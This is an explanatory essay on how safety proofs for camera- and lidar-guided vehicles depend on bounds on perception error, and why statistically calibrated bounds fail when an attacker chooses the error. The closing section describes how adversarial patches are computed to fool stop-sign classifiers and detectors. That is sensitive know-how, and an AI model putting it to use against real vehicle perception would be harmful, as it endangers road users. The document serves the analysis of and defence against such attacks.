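# Adversarial and physical attacks on perception error bounds in safety proofs

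## How a safety proof uses a bound on perception error

A safety proof for an autonomous machine shows mathematically that the machine, starting from any of a stated set of conditions, never enters a state its designers have declared unsafe, such as a car touching the obstacle ahead or an aircraft leaving the runway. Control engineers have mature methods for such proofs when the machine measures its own state directly. The proofs are harder when the machine steers by camera or by lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser light to measure distance. A neural network turns the image or the laser returns into a position, a distance or a list of objects, and the rest of the machine acts on that output. Nobody can write down which pixels a camera will record for each state of the world, so the proof cannot include an equation for the camera.

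A common way around this is to leave images out of the proof and describe the perception system only by its *perception error*, the difference between what the system reports and what is true. The proof assumes that this error never exceeds an *error bound*. The result is a *closed-loop proof*, which covers the whole cycle of sensing, deciding and moving rather than the neural network alone. The bound is a single number that has to account for every effect of light, lenses and training data. How much the proof still guarantees when an attacker chooses the error depends on how the proof uses the bound and where the designers got it.

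### The loop in equations

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write the cycle in three lines:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

y(k) = g(x(k)) + v(k)

u(k) = h(y(k))

Here k is the time step and x(k) is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. The function f describes the physics by giving the next state from the current state and the command u(k). The function g extracts from the state the quantity that the perception system is supposed to report, such as the distance to the car in front. The perception output is y(k), the perception error is v(k), and the controller h is a fixed rule that maps perception output to a command.

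The middle line is true by definition, because v(k) is the network's output minus the true value. It therefore includes any error caused by fog, a dirty lens or bad training. The next step, where the designers write |v(k)| ≤ b for some number b, could be false, and their proofs rely on it.

Some researchers model the camera instead. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a small image generator whose inputs are the machine's state and a few physical quantities such as lighting, each confined to an interval. They then check a braking controller against every image the generator can produce. On a colour-image benchmark for emergency braking, their procedure classified over 80% of the state space as either safe or unsafe. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds for a real car only to the extent that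 the generator matches the real camera. A bound on v is appealing largely because it needs no generator.

### A car that has to stop

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m to stop. Its perception system reports the distance to a stationary obstacle ahead, and its designers trust that report to within 2 m. They therefore program the car to brake fully, and to keep braking, as soon as the reported distance falls to 35.3 m.

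If the bound holds, the car always stops in time. Suppose the network reports 2 m too much. The brakes then come on at a true distance of 33.3 m, and the car halts at the obstacle with nothing to spare. Suppose it reports 2 m too little: the brakes come on at 37.3 m and the car halts 4 m short. Every error in between leaves a gap somewhere between zero and 4 m. (The example assumes continuous readings and brakes that bite instantly. At 20 m/s a car that reads its sensor ten times a second covers 2 m between readings, and a real design would have to add that to the trigger distance.)

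In the notation above, x contains the true distance and the speed, g extracts the distance, h is the rule "brake fully from 35.3 m", and b is 2 m. The arithmetic can be done by hand because the controller makes only one decision. Most controllers act on a new estimate at every step, so an error at one step changes the states in which later errors occur.

### Computing every state the machine could reach

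Reachability analysis handles that case by tracking sets instead of single states. The *reachable set* at a given time is the set of all states the system could be in, given its start and the errors allowed. The computation begins with the set X₀ of all permitted starting states. For each state in the set, it allows every error from −b to b, which gives a range of perception outputs. It passes that range through the controller to get a range of commands, then passes the states and commands through the physics. The resulting states form X₁, and repeating the procedure gives X₂ and so on up to the last step, T. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for T steps.

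For the braking car, the set of final gaps runs from 0 to 4 m. If the designers kept the trigger at 35.3 m but allowed an error of 3 m, the set would run from −1 to 5 m. Negative gaps are collisions, so the proof would fail.

Software can rarely compute these sets exactly, so it computes shapes that enclose them. Geng and colleagues use Taylor models, which describe a set by a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to cover the polynomial's approximation error. The proof is still sound when an enclosure is too large, because if the enclosure misses the unsafe states, so does the true set. But the excess accumulates from step to step, and it accumulates faster when b is larger. Once the enclosure touches the unsafe region, the analysis can't prove safety, so designers always have a reason to want b small.

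This computation does not depend on how likely an error is or what caused it. It covers every sequence of errors of size at most b, including one that takes the most harmful permitted value at every step. The proof therefore covers malicious errors as fully as accidental ones, but only if they stay within b.

### Bounds that the designers assume

In one family of methods the designers state a worst case at the outset. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build theirs on an established tool, the control barrier function. This is a function B of the state that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set. The controller may choose any command u that satisfies

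dB/dt ≥ −α(B(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set B may fall quickly. At the edge, where B is zero, it may not fall at all, and so the state never crosses.

The rule presupposes that the controller has the true state x. With a camera it has only an estimate, x̂ = x + e, where e is the perception error and the designers assume |e| ≤ ε. The measurement-robust version evaluates the rule at the estimate and demands a surplus:

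dB/dt at x̂ ≥ −α(B(x̂)) + ε (L₁ + L₂|u|).

The constants L₁ and L₂ measure how fast the quantities in the rule can change as the state changes, so the surplus covers any true state within ε of the estimate. The surplus also grows with the size of the command, because a larger command based on a wrong estimate does more damage. Dean and colleagues proved that a controller which always satisfies this stricter rule keeps the true state in the safe set, as long as the error stays below ε and the functions in the rule are smooth enough.

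They tested the rule on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to keep its balance. When 0.2 was subtracted from every measurement of the pitch angle, the Segway left the safe set under the ordinary barrier rule but stayed inside under the robust rule with ε = 0.2. In a second test, the measurements came from a regression model trained on 800 camera images, and the outcome was the same. The largest estimation error in the robust controller's run was 0.201, slightly above the value it assumed. An error above the bound therefore does not necessarily cause an accident, but the theorem no longer applies, and safety depends on whatever slack the design happens to have.

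The approach also fails when ε is too large, because no command then satisfies the stricter rule. Dean and colleagues therefore require the perception system's error in each state to be small enough that some command still satisfies the rule, and they ask for denser training data where that tolerance is tight. They also note that machine learning research tends to report average errors, whereas a safety proof needs a bound at every point.

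A *perception contract* is derived from the errors a controller can tolerate. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) starts with a controller that is provably safe when perception is perfect. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The contract is a set of pairs, each a true state and an estimate of it, for which acting on the estimate still preserves the invariant. The contract for a lane-keeping car permits larger errors in the middle of the lane, where the car can tolerate them, than at the edge.

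For the braking car, the contract is much looser than a fixed 2 m error bound. A reported distance of 500 m does no harm when the true distance is 200 m, and a report that is too low at any distance only stops the car early. The contract only has to rule out a report above 35.3 m when the true distance reaches 33.3 m and the brakes are still off.

A contract splits the safety argument into two parts. The first is to show that the machine is safe whenever perception meets the contract, and the second is to show that perception does meet it. Astorga and colleagues can prove the first with standard verification tools, but they can only test the second, because there is no formal specification of which images go with which true states. They applied the method to a lane-following electric vehicle and a farm robot that drives between crop rows, learning each contract from a finite set of images.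 They also note that a contract gives a precise target to anyone searching for images on which the perception system fails. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from safety to stability, meaning that the machine settles towards its intended path, and uses such contracts to find the conditions in which a camera-guided landing system can operate.

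Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, make the adversary explicit. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, again writes the estimate as x + e with e bounded, and treats e as the move of an opponent who wants the machine to fail. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, negative inside the failure region. The method assigns to each starting state the value

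V(x) = the smallest l reached along the way, when the opponent picks the worst permitted errors.

If V(x) is positive, no sequence of permitted errors can make the machine fail when it starts in state x. A numerical solver computes V over a grid of states, working backwards in time from the failure region. For simple controllers, the calculation also yields the worst error sequence, which gives the designers a counterexample wherever the proof fails.

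A rover study by Lin and colleagues shows why the worst case has to be computed rather than estimated from random simulations. The rover navigates in the dark, and the permitted position error grows by 0.1 m for every second since it last switched on its headlights. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each starting state on the grid, with errors drawn at random within the bound, and recorded the worst outcome for each state. The random runs missed many states that RoVer-CoRe correctly identified as unsafe, because errors have to follow a particular pattern over time to cause harm, and random draws seldom produce it. Simulation with random noise is therefore weak evidence about errors chosen by an attacker.

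Lin and colleagues' other study concerns an aircraft that taxies at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline, with a neural network estimating its offset and heading from a wing-mounted camera. They measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator and set bounds wide enough to cover a chosen share of them. The aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds with bounds covering up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7% the same controller was unsafe, though controllers with other settings were still provably safe.

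However, the proportion of runs with an error outside the bounds can be much higher than the proportion of images with one. If the aircraft takes ten images a second and each independently has a 0.32% chance of such an error, about 47% of 20-second runs contain at least one. Real errors tend to come in clumps, so the true proportion of runs may well be lower, but it can't be calculated from the per-image rate alone.

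### Bounds estimated from data

*Conformal prediction* turns errors measured on past data into a bound that holds for a new case with a chosen probability, called the *coverage*. The method needs one number, called a score, for each past case. For a safety proof, the useful score is the largest perception error in an entire run, because a bound on it holds at every step of the run at once. Each run contributes only one score, so the strong correlation between neighbouring images no longer matters.

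*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) computes the bound from K past scores and an acceptable failure probability δ by sorting the scores from smallest to largest and taking the one in position (K+1)(1−δ), rounded up. For the braking car, the designers might record 999 approaches to an obstacle and note the largest distance error in each. For a 99% bound, they compute 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 and take the 990th smallest of the 999 values, say 2 m, as their error bound.

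Suppose we rank the new run and the 999 calibration runs by their largest error. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, it is equally likely to land on any of the 1,000 ranks. Its error exceeds the 990th smallest calibration value only if it ranks among the ten largest, and the chance of that is at most 1%. This holds for any error distribution and any neural network.

The bound relies on the assumption that nothing distinguishes the new run from past runs. Formally, this is called *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the new and past runs would not change their joint probability. In practice, engineers justify the assumption by arguing that the runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, since such draws are always exchangeable.

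The recipe needs K ≥ (1−δ)/δ calibration runs, which means at least 99 for 99% coverage. With fewer, it returns an infinite bound. The 99% is an average over the draw of the calibration runs as well as over the new run, so a bound computed from one particular set of 999 runs may have true coverage a little above or below 99%. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of that coverage for continuous scores. With these numbers it has a mean of 99% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so an unlucky set might give 98.4%. A guarantee for the particular set in hand requires a higher quantile and therefore more runs. To be 99% sure of at least 99% coverage, the simplest correction in the survey needs roughly 23,000 runs, though sharper versions need far fewer.

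Conformal bounds can also be used while the machine is running. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the perception system of a taxiing aircraft outputs a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A filter, called a shield, then permits an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. Sometimes no action passes, and the aircraft has to stop or hand over to a human.

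### From a quantile to a theorem about the whole run

Geng and colleagues join the statistical bound to reachability analysis. In its plainest form their method takes the largest error in each recorded run, takes the appropriate quantile of those values as the bound, and computes worst-case reachable sets X₁, …, X_T with that bound. Their theorem then gives

P[ x(k) ∈ X_k for every step k ] ≥ 1 − α,

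where α is the failure probability the designers accept. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The proof takes two steps. The reachable sets contain every trajectory whose errors respect the bound, so a trajectory can leave them only if some error exceeded the bound. By the choice of the quantile, that happens with probability at most α.

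The probability P in the theorem is taken over a starting state drawn from a distribution D₀ and a whole sequence of errors drawn from a joint distribution 𝒱. Neither distribution has to be known, and the errors within one run may be correlated in any way. But the recorded runs and the new run must all come from these same two distributions, and an attacker who picks the errors violates this requirement by replacing 𝒱.

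Geng and colleagues extend the plain form with a bound that varies with the state. Perception errors are often large in only a few places, such as a corner where lidar returns are hard to interpret, and a single bound would have to be large enough for the worst place everywhere. They divide the state space into regions, compute a separate quantile for each, and make the regions' failure probabilities add up to α, so the chance that any region's bound fails is at most α. An older method computes a separate bound for every time step, which divides α much more finely. For 90 steps and 95% overall coverage, each step gets a failure probability of 0.056%, which by the formula above requires at least 1,799 runs for the bound to be finite.

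Their main test is Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. One neural network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 greyscale image, and another controls the thrust. Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps with blur added to the images. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. The groups need to be separate because if the same runs were used to choose the regions and compute the bounds, the results would look better on those runs than on new ones.

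The errors stayed within the bounds for the whole run in 94.7% to 96.1% of the test runs, depending on the number of regions, against a target of 95%. The figures just below 95% are consistent with the theorem, because chance variation in 1,500 calibration runs and 2,000 test runs easily produces differences of that size. With seven regions, the total width of the reachable sets, summed over the 90 steps, was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best competing method, which varies the bound with time. However, the computation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the competing method.

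The second test uses a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar, again with 4,000 runs, but of 50 steps each. With three or more cuts through the state space, coverage was 96.6% to 97.7%, and every such version kept the car provably more than 20 cm from the walls. Coverage probably exceeds 95% because the method adds up the regions' failure probabilities, which is a cautious way to combine them.

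Geng and colleagues describe the blur in Mountain Car as a distribution shift. It was one for the perception network, which had trained on images of varying contrast without blur. But the blur was present in both the calibration and test runs, so it was not a shift for the theorem, and the bound already included its effect.

The recorded runs must also use the same controller as the proof, because the controller determines which states the machine visits and therefore which images the camera takes. Geng and colleagues record every run with the controller they later verify. Scarbro and colleagues face the same requirement with their shield. Their safety guarantee would follow directly if the calibration images came from the states that the shielded aircraft visits, but the shield changes which states those are. The designers of the braking car must therefore set the trigger at 35.3 m first,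 record the 999 approaches with that trigger, and only then check that the 990th smallest value is no more than 2 m. If that value is 1.5 m and they move the trigger to 34.8 m, the car will get closer before braking than it did in the recorded runs, so they need new runs to justify the new bound.

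## What the proof guarantees once an attacker chooses the error

Geng and colleagues' theorem combines a reachability claim with a statistical claim, and only the reachability claim still applies when an attacker chooses the errors. The reachability claim is that the computed sets contain every run whose errors stay within b, whether those errors are accidental or deliberate. The statistical claim is that the errors stay within b with probability at least 1 − α, but it applies only to runs that arise in the same way as the calibration runs.

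The theorem therefore remains true under attack, but its premise no longer holds. To repair the proof, the designers can leave the reachability claim as it is and need only find a bound b that they can justify for attacks as well as for weather.

An attacker may not need to tamper with anything the sensor sees, because the 99% is an average over all the conditions in the calibration runs and need not hold under conditions the attacker chooses. With 999 calibration runs and a 99% target, nine runs had errors above the bound. Suppose all nine took place with a low sun behind the obstacle. Someone who leaves a broken-down van on a west-facing road at sunset can then expect an error above the bound far more often than 1% of the time.

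### The braking car under attack

The braking car needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s and starts braking when the reported distance to the obstacle is 35.3 m. If an attack makes the obstacle appear 8 m farther away than it is, the car starts braking at a true distance of 27.3 m. Braking at 6 m/s² over that distance lowers the square of the speed by 2 × 6 × 27.3 ≈ 328, from 400 to 72, so the car hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h).

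For any constant error e above 2 m, the same arithmetic gives an impact speed of √(12(e − 2)) m/s, up to the full 20 m/s.

| Report too far by | True distance when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 33.8 m | stops 0.5 m short |
| 2 m | 33.3 m | stops at the obstacle |
| 2.5 m | 32.8 m | hits at 2.4 m/s |
| 8 m | 27.3 m | hits at 8.5 m/s |
| 35.3 m or more, or no report at all | brakes never act | hits at 20 m/s |

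The proof's guarantee still holds for an error of 1.5 m, and the car stops half a metre short whether a dirty lens or a saboteur caused the error. Beyond 2 m, the impact speed rises steeply at first because it grows with the square root of the excess, so an attack that barely exceeds the bound can already dent a bumper.

However, the bound applies to the total error, which includes the network's own error. If the network's report is already 1 m too high, an attack that adds 1.5 m produces an error of 2.5 m and causes a collision. If the attack simply adds to the ordinary error, the designers can estimate how often an extra 1.5 m would exceed the bound by counting the calibration runs in which the report was already more than 0.5 m too high.

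An error in the other direction only makes the car stop early. If the obstacle appears 8 m closer than it is, the car stops 10 m short, which could be a problem for the driver behind.

Some proofs include an attacker in their assumptions. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that an attacker or some interference can change the camera image by at most δ. The paper computes a range containing every output the network could produce for such an image, which gives a bound η on the error in the estimated state. If a reachability analysis using η finds no unsafe state, no attack of size up to δ can cause a failure within the next T steps. This guarantee holds against a deliberate attacker because it relies on a limit to how much the attacker can change the image, not on past data.

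The method takes a lot of computation, though. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the network step on small networks that judge whether a handwritten digit in a 28 × 28 image is odd or even. For one network, where an output near 0 means even and one near 1 means odd, the computed error bounds over 100 images averaged about 0.1 in each direction and reached −0.25 and +0.29 at worst. They demonstrated the control step on a separate example because their method was not yet efficient enough to combine the two steps. They also assumed the network makes no errors on unaltered images. Someone still has to justify δ, which is hard when the attacker can repaint part of the scene.

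### How far coverage can fall

Many attacks succeed only some of the time, and for these a general inequality is useful. Let P be the distribution of the largest error in a normal run and Q its distribution in an attacked run. The *total variation distance* measures how much they differ. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the usual definition:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

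The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. One of the events A is "the largest error is at most b". In normal runs this event has a probability of at least 1 − α. In attacked runs its probability can differ from the normal one by at most TV, and so

coverage under attack ≥ 1 − α − TV.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) proves that coverage changes by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the calibration distribution and the new one. Coverage here is averaged over the draw of the calibration data as well as the test point. The paper adds that no coverage guarantee is possible in general when the new distribution can be anything.

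If an attack always exceeds the bound, the event "the largest error is above b" has probability 1 in attacked runs and at most α in normal ones. The distance is therefore at least 1 − α, and the lower limit on coverage is zero or less. For example, if no normal run ever has an error above 3 m and an attack always produces an error of 8 m, the distance is exactly 1. With α = 1%, the lower limit on coverage is then −1%, which guarantees nothing. The actual coverage is zero, because every attacked run breaks the bound.

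The inequality is much less informative about attacks that stay within the bound. Suppose the largest errors in normal runs are spread smoothly between 0.2 m and 1.9 m, and an attack makes the largest error exactly 1.5 m every time. Normal runs almost never produce exactly 1.5 m, so the total variation distance is again 1 and the limit is again −1%, even though the true coverage is 100%. Total variation measures how much the attacked errors differ from normal ones, whether or not the difference is dangerous. When designers know that an attack can't push the error above b, they should use the reachability claim directly, without comparing distributions.

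*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a sharper inequality by replacing total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which depends only on the probabilities of events of the form "the error is at most t". This distance is often much smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version can support a 90% interval, while the total variation version can't at any setting. The sharper inequality doesn't help with the braking car, though. With t = b, the event has a probability of at least 1 − α in normal runs and zero under an attack that always pushes the error above b, so this distance is also at least 1 − α.

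### Why bounds widened for drift do not help

Statisticians have worked on conformal prediction under changing conditions for years, and it is natural to ask whether their corrections would absorb an attack. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, started from gradual drift. On data about electricity use in Australia, ordinary conformal prediction aimed for 90% coverage and fell far below it for a long stretch. Their remedy gives each past case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with larger weights for cases that should resemble the new one, such as recent ones. The loss of coverage is then at most

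Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i),

where d_i is the total variation distance between the full sequence of data and the same sequence after the new case and case i trade places. If the heavily weighted cases resemble the new one, the loss is small, and on the electricity data the weighted method stayed close to 90%. Barber and colleagues say openly that the method handles unknown departures from exchangeability only as long as they are small.

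If an attack produces errors larger than any on record, every d_i equals 1, because anyone could tell from the errors which position holds the attacked run. The possible loss is then W/(1 + W), where W is the sum of the weights. The designers could shrink this loss by giving all their data little weight, but the method returns a finite error bound only if 1/(1 + W) ≤ α. For α = 1% this means W ≥ 99, so the possible loss is at least 99 percentage points, which cancels the whole 99% guarantee. Any choice of weights therefore gives either an infinite error bound or an empty guarantee.

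Other corrections require more information about the change. One established method weights each past case by how much more likely it is under the new conditions than under the old, which requires a good estimate of that ratio. Correia and Louizos learn the weights from unlabeled samples of the new conditions, and tested this on photographs with added noise or fog and on images from wildlife cameras. A defender will seldom have samples of an attack before it happens. Even with perfect samples, reweighting can only set the bound to one of the past errors, so if none of the 999 calibration runs had an error above 3 m, no choice of weights will produce a bound of 8 m.

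A larger statistical safety margin doesn't help much either. To keep 99% coverage under every change of distribution up to a distance TV, the designers need a normal coverage of 99% plus TV. Coverage can't exceed 100%, and with 999 runs even the largest recorded error guarantees only 99.9%, so TV can be at most 0.9 percentage points. The designers could instead declare a bound of 8 m and move the trigger to 41.3 m, though this would sometimes mean stopping 16 m short. That might be a sensible design if they had reason to believe that attackers can't produce an error of 9 m. The reason would have to come from a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker can change, by how much and with what knowledge. Conformal methods designed for attacks also start from a threat model.

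### Averaging the attacks in

An engineer might reply that all this concerns the attacked runs, and that hardly any runs are attacked. Let q be the fraction of runs in which an attack succeeds, and suppose the remaining runs are like the calibration runs. The probability of a failure is then at most

(1 − q)α + q.

With α = 1% and one successful attack in a thousand runs, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.1%. With one in a hundred, it rises to just under 2%. If attackers prefer the easy runs, the remaining runs are a little harder than average, but α + q is still a valid limit. On this view, an attack is a rare cause of failure, like a tyre blowout, and belongs in the same budget.

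*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, treats errors in a model of the world similarly. It concludes that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a proof shows safety for n steps relative to the model, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01% and 1,000 steps, this is about 90%.

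The formulas are correct, but q and ε need evidence, and evidence about attackers goes out of date in a way that evidence about lenses doesn't. If a fleet has completed 300,000 runs without a successful attack, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of successful attacks has been below about one in 100,000 runs. That bound applies next month only if next month's attackers resemble last month's. This is the exchangeability assumption again, but attackers may have since read about the fleet's weaknesses. People who mean no harm also change their behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a million safe miles suggest a failure rate below one in a million, but that this estimate may stop holding if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and drive more aggressively around them.

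An average also hides how attacks are distributed over time and place. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 runs a day for 1,000 days, with q = 0.1% overall. Attackers might succeed 100 times every day, or they could do nothing for 999 days and then succeed in all 100,000 runs on the last day, using a method that works on every car with the same software. The formula gives 1.1% in both cases. Similarly, a fleet-wide q of one in a million understates the risk to a car approaching the one junction where someone has put up a working patch.

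Redundancy has a related weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that in ordinary safety engineering, two components that each fail at most once in n cases fail together at most once in n² cases if their failures are independent. They mention object detection with different sensors as a possible application. With independent failures, two detectors that each miss one obstacle in a thousand would both miss the same obstacle once in a million. An attacker who can fool both will do so at the same moment, so the failures are no longer independent and the n² bound no longer holds.

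Averaging still has some merit. Anyone can drop a stone from a motorway bridge, yet nobody demands a proof that cars are safe against it. An insurer estimating the expected cost of a fleet needs a value for q, and a low one may prove accurate for years. But q is a forecast of what people will do and has much weaker support than α, so adding the two produces a single figure that appears as well supported as α. It is more honest to state α for runs without an attack and the largest tolerable error for runs with one.

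### Accident and attack in the car industry's standards

The car industry divides the problem between separate documents. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system that misjudges a scene in low sun. It also covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but not cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers those, with requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems from concept to decommissioning. In the countries that apply it, UN Regulation 155 legally requires a manufacturer to have a certified cybersecurity management system, and to assess and treat the risks to a vehicle type, before the authorities approve that type.

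Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer argues that dangerous scenes are rare enough, and an error bound from calibration runs fits well into that argument. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers instead rate how feasible an attack is, for instance by the time, expertise and equipment it takes. This avoids having to guess q and is closer to what a proof against attackers needs.

Attacks on perception fit awkwardly into this division. ISO 21448 covers this kind of weakness, since an intact network misreads an unusual scene, but the attacker's intent makes it a security matter. Someone who sticks a printed pattern on a road sign breaks into no computer and forges no message, so a security team that looks for intrusions could easily leave the case to the safety team, whose standard excludes attacks. An error bound can also pass from one team to the other without being checked against attacks. The safety team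 measures a bound of 2 m in ordinary traffic, and the security team finds a proof on file, based on that bound, that the car always stops.

### Adversaries in the debate on guaranteed safe AI

A wider argument about proofs for AI systems depends on the same issue. Dalrymple and colleagues build their guarantees from a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which states the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. For the braking car, the world model is the equations of motion and the error bound, the specification is "never touch the obstacle", and the verifier is reachability analysis.

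Dalrymple and colleagues argue for proofs on the grounds that testing alone is likely to be inadequate against adversaries. People, or other AI systems, will try to defeat an AI system's safety measures, and they may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. This is persuasive, but it also counts against any proof that takes its error bound from test data. Conformal prediction makes the inference from tests rigorous, but it still needs new inputs to resemble the old ones, and Dalrymple and colleagues criticise empirical evaluation for the same assumption.

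Their framework can include an attacker. A world model may list a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning probabilities, and the verifier then has to check all of them, just as reachability analysis checks every error up to b. The world model in their example of translating software between programming languages includes a threat model. They mention no threat model in their self-driving car example, where they list models of other road users, the weather, the car's own components and human preferences. They expect these models to be stochastic and partly learned from data, and an attacker is hard to fit into such a model for the same reasons that q is hard to estimate.

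Elsewhere they suggest that designers may want to model sensors at the strictest level of their scale, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. This is too strict for a car with a single distance sensor. If the sensor may report anything at any time, it may report 100 m until impact, and no controller that relies on it can both drive and be safe. A workable model has to be stricter than a probabilistic one but still limit the errors to those that a specified attacker can cause.

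They also favour hardware, including sensors, that provably reveals tampering. That would help against someone who opens the camera's housing, but not against a printed patch, because the camera is untouched and accurately records the misleading scene.

Critics doubt that such world models are possible. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021, was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk. He regards autonomous cars as the best test case, because many lives and much money depend on them,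 and no car comes with a formal guarantee that it won't crash. He also argues that if adversaries make strong guarantees about the physical world necessary, and engineers can only produce estimates, the approach fails in the cases its advocates consider most important.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, argues that a model can be sound without being exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. This is a good defence of error bounds in general, and it covers unknown errors from fog or glare. When an attacker chooses the error, though, soundness depends on how far the attacker can push the reading, so a bound that is sound for ordinary traffic may be unsound against someone who can print an adversarial pattern.

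The reply also relies on a runtime monitor, which compares incoming data with the model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious system when they disagree. In the braking car example, the monitor may have little time to do this. Under the 8 m attack, the car passes the last point at which it could still stop when its display reads 41.3 m. The monitor has to detect the error before then, even though the readings fall at the correct rate of 20 m every second.

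In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather see people do the threat modelling directly. He is at least half right about error bounds. The proof replaces the question of whether the car is safe with the question of whether its distance error stays below 2 m, and calibration runs can't settle that when an attacker chooses the error. But the new question is much easier to investigate, because a security team can take the car to a test track and try to make it report a distance that violates its perception contract.

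## Patches on road signs

Security researchers have run tests of this kind on road signs since 2017. Their usual tool is the *adversarial patch*, a printed pattern computed to make a perception model err on camera images that contain it. A *hiding attack* makes the system miss a real sign, while an *appearing attack* makes it report a sign that isn't there. Road signs suit attackers because anyone can walk up to one, and the attack doesn't require touching the car.

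### How an attacker computes a patch

An image classifier turns pixels into a score for each possible label. Someone who knows the network can calculate which pixel changes raise the score of a wrong label fastest, make those changes, and repeat. On a stored image, changes too faint for people to notice are often enough to produce a wrong label. A real sign is harder to attack because the camera captures it from a new distance and angle in every frame, printers can't reproduce every colour, and the attacker can't control the background.

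Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these difficulties into the calculation. Their method, RP2 (short for Robust Physical Perturbations), searches for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*).

The last term favors patterns that make the network err. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign, f is the network, y* is the label the attacker wants, and J is a penalty that shrinks as the network's output approaches y*. The pictures, some photographed and some simulated, cover many distances, angles and lighting conditions. Tᵢ tilts and scales the pattern to match picture i. A pattern that works from only one position has a high average penalty.

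The other terms keep the pattern practical. M is a mask that confines the pattern to a fixed area of the sign, and Eykholt and colleagues shaped their mask to look like graffiti. NPS, the non-printability score, is zero when the printer can produce every colour in the pattern and grows as the colours get further from printable ones. The weight λ sets how strongly the calculation favours a faint pattern.

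"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" describes black and white stickers designed to make a classifier label a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The classifier gave that label at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in the stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph. Some margins were small. At 5 feet and 15 degrees, the wrong label scored 0.39 and the right one 0.30.

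Eykholt and colleagues also had advantages that an attacker wouldn't have on a road. They knew the network's internal weights, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the attack's success rate against this classifier averaged 70%.

### From classifiers to detectors

A moving car needs a detector, a network that finds and labels objects in the whole scene, because nobody crops the images for it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that the RP2 signs did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. It argued that a detector is probably harder to attack because it has to find its own box around the sign, and the box shifts from frame to frame.

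Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to the YOLO v2 detector. YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 × 19 grid, proposes five boxes per cell (1,805 in all), and discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. The new objective for a hiding attack is to lower the highest stop-sign probability in any box until no box passes the threshold, and for an appearing attack it is to raise a box's score. The calculation also moves and rotates the sign at random, because early patterns stopped working when the sign changed position in the image.

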